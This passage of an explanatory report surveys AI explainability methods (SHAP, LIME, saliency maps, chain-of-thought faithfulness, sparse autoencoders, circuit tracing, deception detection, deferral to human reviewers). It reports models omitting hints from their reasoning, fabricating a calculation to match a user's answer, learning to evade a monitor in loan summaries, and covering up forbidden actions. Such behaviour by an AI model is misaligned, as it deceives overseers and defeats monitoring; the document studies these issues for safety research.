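Here φᵢ is the share of feature i, d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The number of features in S is |S|, and "!" means factorial. The value v(S) is the score when the features in S are as they were for this man and the rest are as they were for the people we compare him with. With two features, both weights are ½:

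- Time near the door: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 20) = 40
- Large bag: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 30) = 30

The two shares add up to 70. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built the popular method SHAP on this rule and proved that no other method of its type has all the same desirable properties.

The shares change if we compare the man with someone else. In a luggage hall, where the typical person has a large bag and passes through quickly, the comparison score is 20. The long wait then accounts for all 60 points of the difference and the bag for none. Both answers are correct, but for different comparisons. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that none is free of assumptions and that researchers should report the assumptions along with the result.

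Real software has more features, and 20 features form over a million sets, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample of sets. SHAP also mixes one person's values with another's, which can create impossible cases, such as someone who spent ten minutes at the door during a two-minute visit. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a dishonest developer can exploit such cases to make a biased model's explanations look harmless.

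### Approximating the model near one case

Another method, LIME, approximates the model with a simple linear formula that is valid only near the case being explained. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits the formula to the scores. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Because LIME chooses the copies at random, two runs can give different explanations. In tests on artificial data, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME.

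LIME and SHAP can also differ because they measure different things. Suppose a person's score rises during the first ten minutes near a door and then levels off. For a man who has been there for 40 minutes, LIME would give time a coefficient of about zero, since a minute more or less wouldn't change his score. SHAP would attribute a large share of his score to time, because most people leave within two minutes and score much lower.

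### Heat maps and how researchers test them

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that contributed most to a score. The simplest kind, a gradient map, shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM uses the coarse grid in one of the network's last layers, so it highlights regions instead of single pixels. Guided backpropagation resembles a gradient map but discards negative values while working backwards through the network.

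Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on anything the network has learned. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In another they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a map looks the same after either change, it can't be explaining what the original network learned.

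Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects and needs no training. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one, was harder to judge. After several layers were randomized, its map lost the original pattern of positive and negative values but still showed the outline of a bird, so an analyst could easily have mistaken it for a real explanation.

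Later work has made this test less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version. Results also vary between networks. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of an image, changed substantially in the shuffled-label test of Adebayo and colleagues. But in *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of diseased crops, SmoothGrad maps still correlated at 0.75 with the originals after the researchers randomised the network's final classifier, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only alongside others because of its known shortcomings.

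A Grad-CAM map can pass a randomisation test and still be too coarse to be useful. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the maps of hands vanished when the researchers randomised the network, as they should. But each cell of the map covered a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so the maps could not separate individual fingers. In a wide shot of a shop, one such patch might contain a customer's whole hand and the bottle it is holding.

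Deletion tests check faithfulness more directly, by removing the parts that a map highlights and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) does this for video, with separate explanations for the important regions and the important frames. On one set of cooking videos, its chosen frames scored 0.82 on a measure of the confidence lost when they were removed, compared with 0.11 and 0.12 for two earlier methods. On another set, the chosen frames were important but not sufficient, because the model could not make the same prediction from them alone.

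Deleting part of an input leaves a gap that has to be filled, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of filler can change which method ranks best. A black square over a hand, for example, may lower the score just because the model's training data contained nothing like it. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026) fills the gap with material from other videos that don't contain the action, which should be closer to what the model was trained on.

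### Different explanations of the same decision

A company that tries several explanation methods may get different explanations of the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into this. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. When a network sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the most important words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered (a correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were practically unrelated when compared pixel by pixel (0.001).

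Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Newer work explains much of the conflict. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace it to how methods treat features that work together and features that tend to occur together. At the station, 40 of the 70 points arise only when a long wait and a large bag coincide, and methods divide those points differently:

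| Method | Long wait | Large bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each feature on its own | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Remove each feature from the full case | 60 | 50 | 110 |

With only two features, all three methods put them in the same order, but with more features the order can differ too. Herbinger and colleagues reduce this disagreement by dividing cases into groups and explaining each group separately. Among people with large bags, for example, a long wait adds 60 points by any of these methods.

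The explanation can also change when a developer retrains the model. If people who wait near the door also tend to glance at it, one version of the model may rely on the waiting and an equally accurate version on the glances. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of features can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models and put every pair of features in order. Averaging over many models gives a more stable ranking, but leaves features such as waiting and glancing tied.

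### Why an attribution may not predict what the model will do

An attribution doesn't show how the score would change if the input changed, though people often read it that way. Suppose the software uses only one feature, time near the door. A woman who has been there for ten minutes scores 50, and the average person scores 20. Attributions must add up to the difference between her score and the average, so her time near the door gets +30. It gets +30 whether the score rises or falls with each further minute, so she can't infer from it that leaving sooner would have lowered her score.

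Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete means that the shares add up to the difference between this score and the average score in the comparison group. Linear means that if a model just adds up a separate formula for each feature, each share depends only on that feature's formula. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

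- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the comparison group includes some values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question within that range with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes it further away to give the attribution any chosen value. Two models can therefore have identical attributions even if one's score is rising near the case and the other's is falling. If a person using the attribution to tell them apart is guaranteed to recognise a rising score at least 80% of the time, they can't be guaranteed to recognise a falling one more than 20% of the time. They could do equally well by ignoring the attribution and guessing "rising" at random 80% of the time.

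The theorem describes the worst case, and attributions might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better on images. The image tests concerned single pixels, though, and someone looking at a heat map usually wants to know about a whole region, such as a hand.

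Günther and colleagues (latest version November 2026) extend the negative results to other methods and show when explanations do help. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some possible behaviour of the model on other cases that the decision alone doesn't rule out. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, however many cases it explains, but becomes informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients become informative if the user knows that they can't change too abruptly. A vendor could therefore make its explanations more useful by also disclosing how simple or stable its model is. The proofs cover tabular data, not video.

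Running the model again with nine minutes instead of ten is a more reliable way to find out what happens. This is quick for one question but slow for a general guarantee. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, checking reliably whether any of ten features matters takes about 20,000 runs.

### "No alarm would have sounded if..."

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. If the station's alarm sounds at a score of 60, the man with the bag could be told that it would not have sounded without the bag (30 points) or if he had moved on sooner (20 points). Both statements are true, and a company that gives only one can choose which. Either may be more useful to him than a list of each input's share of the score, because he can dispute it or act on it.

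How much a person can infer from a counterfactual explanation depends on how the software found it. Suppose an alarm sounded after 12 minutes, and the explanation is that it would not have sounded after eight. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual strong if it is the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. If this one is strong, the alarm would also have sounded after nine minutes. A weak counterfactual is any change that reverses the decision, so it shows only what would have happened at eight minutes, not at seven or nine. In practice, programs search for a nearby change without guaranteeing that it is the nearest, so the counterfactuals they supply are weak.

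The smallest change for the software may not be the easiest for the person. Someone waiting for a slow friend can't leave the door four minutes earlier, though they could have left their bag at home. The advice may also stop working after the software is updated. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites research in which a change that would have reversed one model's decision did not reverse the decision of an equally good model. And because a counterfactual describes only what would have kept the alarm from sounding, a thief who learns that it would not have sounded if they had left after eight minutes has learned how to avoid it.

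### Models that people can understand without a separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should not need such explanations and recommends models that people can follow directly. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Her main example is a set of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs.

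Rudin argues that simple models need not be less accurate than complex ones, because many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. This variety makes explanations unstable, but it also gives developers more models to choose from. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) suggests that policymakers could require interpretable models by default for many high-stakes decisions.

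The argument is strongest for tables in which each column means something. A pixel means nothing by itself, so nobody could write three readable rules about the millions of pixels in a short clip. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take a lot of expertise and computing, and that interpretability is harder to define for images. But she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow. These were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

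Researchers have since extended a related design, the concept bottleneck, to video. The model first scores a set of concepts that people can understand, then decides from those scores alone. In *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the concepts are typical sequences of body poses, objects and scenes. A user could see, for example, whether the model recognised a baseball swing from the twist of the player's body or just from the baseball field. Lee and colleagues report competitive accuracy on four sets of short action clips.

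Only the last step is easy to follow, though. An ordinary neural network still turns the video into features, and its mistakes carry over into the concept scores. A language model also listed the objects and scenes that usually accompany each action. If a shop used the same method for "shoplifting", the list might include "concealed goods", and the concept scores would then depend on a guess about the shopper's purpose, made before the step that people can check.

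For some security tasks, developers can combine a neural network that finds people with a simple rule about where those people are, like the intrusion zones in the French trial. Staff can then see why a false alarm occurred and correct the rule themselves.

### A faithful heat map of an innocent hand

Suppose the software flags a clip of a shopper putting a bottle into their own bag, and a heat map highlights the shopper's hand. An engineer masks the hand, and the clip's score drops from 90 to 15. This is good evidence that the hand raised the score. But a customer who paid five minutes later could have produced the same clip, and therefore the same score and map.

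The heat map can't add evidence about the shopper, because the software computes it from the clip and the model it already had. If the clip makes theft 6% likely, as in the earlier calculation, even a perfect heat map leaves the probability at 6%, though a till record could change it.

A heat map also doesn't show how the model interpreted the area it highlights. In Rudin's example of a husky photograph, the map explaining the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map explaining "transverse flute". Similarly, maps for "stealing" and "packing" could both highlight the same hand. A written reason could name one of the two actions, but it would need a separate test of whether it reflects how the model reached its decision.

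Knowing the cause of a false alarm, such as the student's hand movement in Baltimore County, still helps developers correct their software and can give staff a reason to discount similar alarms. Rudin describes a network for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images, which referred to the equipment, not the patient. A map that highlighted the word would have been a good reason to distrust the diagnosis, but one that highlighted the lungs would not have shown that the patient had pneumonia.

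## Written reasons and the model's internal computation

A video-language model that flags the bottle clip can also write a reason, such as "the customer hid the bottle from staff". Unlike a heat map, the written reason names an action, but it is more output from the same model, and something else may have caused the alarm.

### How a model writes its reasons

A language model writes one token at a time. It runs the text so far, including its own output, through all its layers once. This is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

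If the model writes "theft" first and its reasons afterwards, the reasons can't have influenced the verdict. Reasons written before the verdict, which researchers call chain of thought, can influence it but don't have to, because the model still has the clip as input and can base the verdict directly on that.

Models also learn to explain things from explanations that people wrote, and these explanations may not match how the model works. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and, in parallel, working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

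*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions that written reasoning must meet to be a faithful explanation. Two of these are that the answer depends on the reasoning and that the reasoning includes every important cause. An explanation that cites only a shopper's furtive glance would fail the second condition if the shopper's clothes had also raised the score. Many researchers don't check whether these conditions are met. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and it classed about 22% as relying on the written reasoning to explain how the model works.

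### Testing reasons with a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to C.
4. They check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

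Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

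In 2025, Anthropic gave hints to models trained to reason at length before answering, and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned the hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models from nine model families. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably do better. It also depended on the hint:

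| What the hint said about the wrong answer | Cases | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models mentioned apparent rule-breaking, such as a stolen answer key, more often than social pressure, such as the professor's opinion. A shop manager's note that "we've had trouble with this man before" is more like the professor's opinion, so models may tend to leave it out.

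The exact percentages are unreliable because they depend on the scoring procedure. When Young used a second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B went from seventh place with 68.3% to first with 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% in this study also doesn't show an improvement on the 39% that Anthropic measured, because Young's hints were more blatant and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments.

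A bigger problem for users is that a model can mention a hint in its reasoning but leave it out of its final answer. Young's keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keywords are a crude measure, but a guard who saw only that model's final answers would not have learned about the hints.

### Incomplete reasons and false ones

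Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it does include, because any short text about billions of calculations has to omit most of them. They replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the text had influenced those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

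They also had small models answer the same question many times. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one of Gemma 3 4B's explanations mentioned the professor was close to 90%. For the other two models, it stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the metadata, extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention for any of the three.

So a failed hint test doesn't prove that everything in the text is false. But the shopper gets only one explanation, not 16, and it may omit what they would want to dispute. If a manager's note changed the verdict, an accurate remark about the shopper's hands would still mislead them about why they were stopped.

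### When a model needs to write things down

Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't solve the task without it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains why by treating a forward pass as a calculation with a limited number of steps, since information can move through each layer only once. A token written in one pass can carry an intermediate result into the next, just as people write down intermediate results when they multiply large numbers on paper. A model that writes enough tokens can therefore solve problems that no single pass can.

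Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a model's written reasoning steps affect its answer. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, put a mistake into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. On school maths problems, only 3.9% of these continuations ended in a wrong answer. The share rose to 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems.

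The researchers had changed numbers in the maths problems but statements in the others, so they also tested changed numbers in harder, multi-step arithmetic. In that test, 64.5% of the continuations went wrong. This suggests that task difficulty mattered much more than the kind of mistake. The pattern was weaker in a model trained for reasoning, which was less likely to reach a wrong answer because of the mistake.

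A model can probably label a two-second clip as theft or shopping in a few steps, so the written reason attached to an alarm may have had little influence on the label. A model that reconstructs a night of file transfers from hundreds of log entries is more likely to rely on its written reasoning, but that reasoning can still omit what led the model to examine one employee and not another.

Models also differ in which problems are too hard for them to solve without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Incomplete written reasoning can still help people catch some misbehaviour, but it may become less useful as models write down less of their reasoning.

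A correct answer doesn't show that the model's stated reasons are the real ones, either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across models and sets of questions. If a shop used its till records to confirm a theft that a model had flagged, it still wouldn't know whether the model had given the real reason for flagging it.

### Reading and changing activations

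Researchers can look for that reason inside the model. During a forward pass, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. The simplest way to read them is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. Engineers could, for example, collect activations from 1,000 clips of theft and 1,000 of ordinary shopping and train a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe succeeded, the activations would contain information that separates the two groups, but the model might not use it for its verdict.

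Flawed labels can also make a probe look more accurate than it is. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether Gemma would ignore a planted mistake, correct it or follow it. The probes were right 99.9% of the time at first, but their labels partly reflected which kind of mistake the researchers had planted. Accuracy fell to 75% after the researchers improved the labels.

Researchers have to change an activation to find out whether it affects the output. In more than 11,000 runs, Jia and Mu pushed Gemma's activations in the direction their probe had identified, and its behaviour did not switch from one type to another. Pushing in eight directions at once changed about a quarter of the cases in which Gemma had followed the mistake. The probes could predict Gemma's behaviour, but the researchers mostly could not use what the probes had picked up to control it.

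A probe finds only what its designers decided to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find a model's concepts without such a list. They are a response to the fact that single neurons often react to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation x as a sum of features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is a number measuring how active that feature is. There may be many thousands of features, but training pushes nearly all the f values to zero for any given input. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give that feature a label, such as "Texas".

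### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features combine to produce an answer. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin". The model could have memorised the whole sentence or worked out the state first.

The researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and mapped which features activated which others:

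1. "Dallas" activated features for Dallas, which activated features for Texas.
2. "Capital" activated features that made the model more likely to name a capital city.
3. The Texas and capital-city features together activated features that favoured "Austin".

The map also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model might have reached the answer without using Texas. Because the map described the substitute model, the researchers tested it on the real one. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

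Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to catch a false written reason. They asked the model for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. The model can't work out such a cosine directly, but it wrote 0.8 as if it had. The map showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4 and for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written calculation changed to match it. In an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model reached the right answer whatever they suggested.

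### What these methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Even in those examples, the maps capture only a small fraction of what the model does. According to Anthropic, understanding the map for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. In the cosine example, the researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find, and an auditor often would not have one.

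The maps leave out how the model selects which earlier words to use, so they couldn't show why it used the user's answer at all. They are also poor at explaining why something didn't happen. When a trick question got the model to start giving instructions for a bomb, the map showed what produced the words but not why the features for refusing stayed inactive.

A map may even show steps that the model didn't take. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the type of substitute that Lindsey and colleagues used. When tested on a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, the substitute could represent a chain of several steps as a set of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. Training the substitute to use few features encouraged this. The California swap is more convincing than the map alone because it changed what the real model wrote.

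Sparse autoencoders have performed poorly in several tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activity were fixed at random values.

| Test | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a property from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
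| Changing the model's output through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If features that are partly random score this well, a good score can't show that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. The trained features may still be meaningful, since the tests may just be too easy. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, reports a similar problem with classification, where the autoencoders' apparent advantage shrank when researchers compared them with stronger simple methods.

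Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked whether such tools help predict what a model will do. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two quantities from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misread the line in only 1 of 30. An AI model had to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour.

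The predictor did no better with a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. Two newer tools that describe activations in words didn't help either. Their descriptions usually included both what had been edited and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where an investigator had to find an odd behaviour that researchers had trained a model to hide. They may therefore work better on behaviour a model has been trained to hide than on ordinary mistakes.

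The right answers came from rerunning the model on edited prompts. As with feature attributions, this is a more practical way to explain a decision. An AI agent proposed the edits, and each investigation cost about $1 to $2.

### Where the field stood in late 2026

Interpretability teams at two leading laboratories have scaled back the aim of fully reverse-engineering models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it would work directly on practical safety problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that isn't stated in a model's output and finding its cause.

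Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, is more hopeful about the original aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a single feature, a V shape that both have in common. His working hypothesis is that researchers can already understand most neurons directly, without sparse autoencoders, even in models with trillions of parameters.

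By contrast, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Both claims can be true, because someone could label every neuron in a model and still not know how the billions of connections between them produce a decision.

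### How to tell what a model believes

Bellot and colleagues calculated that an AI system's past behaviour may not be enough to predict its next choice, so it would help to read its beliefs and goals from its activations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why it is hard to know whether such a reading is right. To test a deception detector, researchers need cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. The label therefore depends on what the model believes and is trying to do, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal.

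In one example, a model summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language. The summaries would look the same whether the model was working out how to get past the monitor or had just picked up a habit of writing that way.

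Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is being dishonest. In a test scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played an agent guarding a secret facility and assured the president that the facility's documents were safe, although the instructions implied otherwise. The test counts this as dishonest. But the reply began with the agent snapping to attention and read like fiction, so the model may have been writing a lying character, as a novelist does, rather than lying itself.

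Instructions may also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it claimed to be Qwen and mostly kept to that claim under questioning. Smith and colleagues suspect that the instruction had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the answer was a mistake, not a lie.

Wrong labels can make a useless detector look good. Suppose researchers label 100 transcripts as deceptive, but 80 are really role-play. A detector that recognises only role-play would flag 80 of the 100 and miss every case of real deception.

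Researchers can label deception more reliably by changing the situation. If a model misleads only people who don't already know the truth, it is more likely to be responding to what they believe. This takes many experiments for each case. It is quicker to use cases in which the model writes that it intends to deceive, but these can't show whether a detector works when the model doesn't write this. Researchers can also train a model to deceive, but *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that what interpretability methods reveal about such models depends strongly on their training.

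Goals are no easier to label. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a probe that learned to distinguish models trained with sparse feedback from those trained with frequent feedback. The probe relies on the assumption that sparse feedback produces goal-directed behaviour, and even high accuracy on this task can't confirm that assumption.

### Security systems in use

Nobody appears to have published a probe or circuit map of any shop camera system, police video tool or intrusion detector in use. The closest examples come from AI companies studying their own models. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has helped investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

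A shop that rents a model over the internet usually can't do the same, because it receives only the model's text, not its activations. Even with full access, its engineers would have to analyze a clip that contains far more data than a sentence about Dallas. Like a heat map, an active feature for stealing would add no evidence about what the shopper meant to do.

The shop could still run the hint test by submitting the same clip twice, once with a note that the customer has been stopped before, and comparing the verdicts. If the note changed the verdict from "shopping" to "theft" in repeated trials, but the written reasons mentioned only the customer's hands, staff would know that those reasons didn't fully explain the alarm.

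## Human review of AI decisions

Most of the systems described so far leave the final decision to a person, but nobody has time to review every case. The software therefore has to decide some cases alone and pass the rest to a person. Researchers call this handoff "deferral".

### Choosing which cases to pass on

The oldest rule for this goes back to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970, according to *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023). Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and asking a person costs c. If the model gives its favoured answer a probability of p, its chance of being wrong is 1 − p, and it should ask when

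1 − p > c

If a mistake is ten times as bad as asking a person, the software should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. This rule assumes that the person gets every case right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes it as the best rule for that special case.

Learning to defer, which researchers introduced in 2018, drops this assumption. The system also estimates r, the chance that the reviewer will get this particular case wrong, and asks when

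1 − p > r + c

Suppose a shop's software is 80% sure about each of two clips, and c is again 0.1:

| Clip | Model's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well lit, with a till record to check | 0.20 | 0.02 | Ask | Ask |
| Too dark to see the hands | 0.20 | 0.35 | Ask | Decide alone |

To estimate r, developers need past cases with both the reviewer's answer and the correct one. They can't easily train a system on its number of mistakes, because a small adjustment to the model usually leaves that number unchanged. Instead, they minimise a smoother measure and hope that this also reduces mistakes. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave the first such measure for learning to defer with a proof that minimising it leads to the best possible rule.

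Later systems can choose between reviewers. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) does this by treating each expert as one more answer the system can give. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also lets the system choose what extra information the expert receives, so a shop's system could send a clip to a guard or a till supervisor, with or without the till record. One natural way of training such a system is flawed because an expensive source of information can count against the best reviewer, even if that reviewer would never use it, and the system then sends the case to a worse one.

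### Confident mistakes

Both rules fail when the model gives a wrong answer a high probability. If it gives "theft" a probability of 99% for a customer who has paid, its estimated chance of error is 1%, and no reviewer sees the clip. Such errors can be frequent, as they were with Dai and colleagues' small shopping model before they trained it.

Learning to defer can correct some overconfidence. If past cases show that the model is often wrong about people packing rucksacks, the system can learn to refer such cases to a human reviewer. But it can't learn about mistakes missing from its training cases, such as those caused by a new camera angle, or about mistakes in the labels. If annotators marked every concealment as theft, a model that does the same will appear correct, and the system won't learn to refer those cases.

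Random checks of confident decisions would show how common these mistakes are but correct very few of them. Suppose the software settles 10,000 cases a day and is confidently wrong about 20. A reviewer who rechecked 100 cases a day at random would find one mistake every five days on average.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). However, they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

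| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or picture | +0.19 |
| AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| People were better alone | +0.46 |

The gain for creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The last two rows are more reliable, and one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe contains an example of each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

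Reviewing an alarm means choosing between set options, and judging whether someone is hiding something is closer to spotting fake reviews than to identifying birds. That is discouraging, but the French shop bill doesn't let software decide alone, so the relevant comparison is between a shopkeeper with the software and one without it. That kind of comparison gave a clearly positive result on average. Bono's randomised trial of Microsoft's phishing agent also compared analysts with and without the agent, and it found large gains.

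In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain of 0.22 is too uncertain to rely on, but the approach is worth testing further. Results varied enormously between experiments, all of which predate today's models. Where models have since become more accurate than people, adding a human reviewer may now reduce accuracy more than it did then.

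### Following wrong advice

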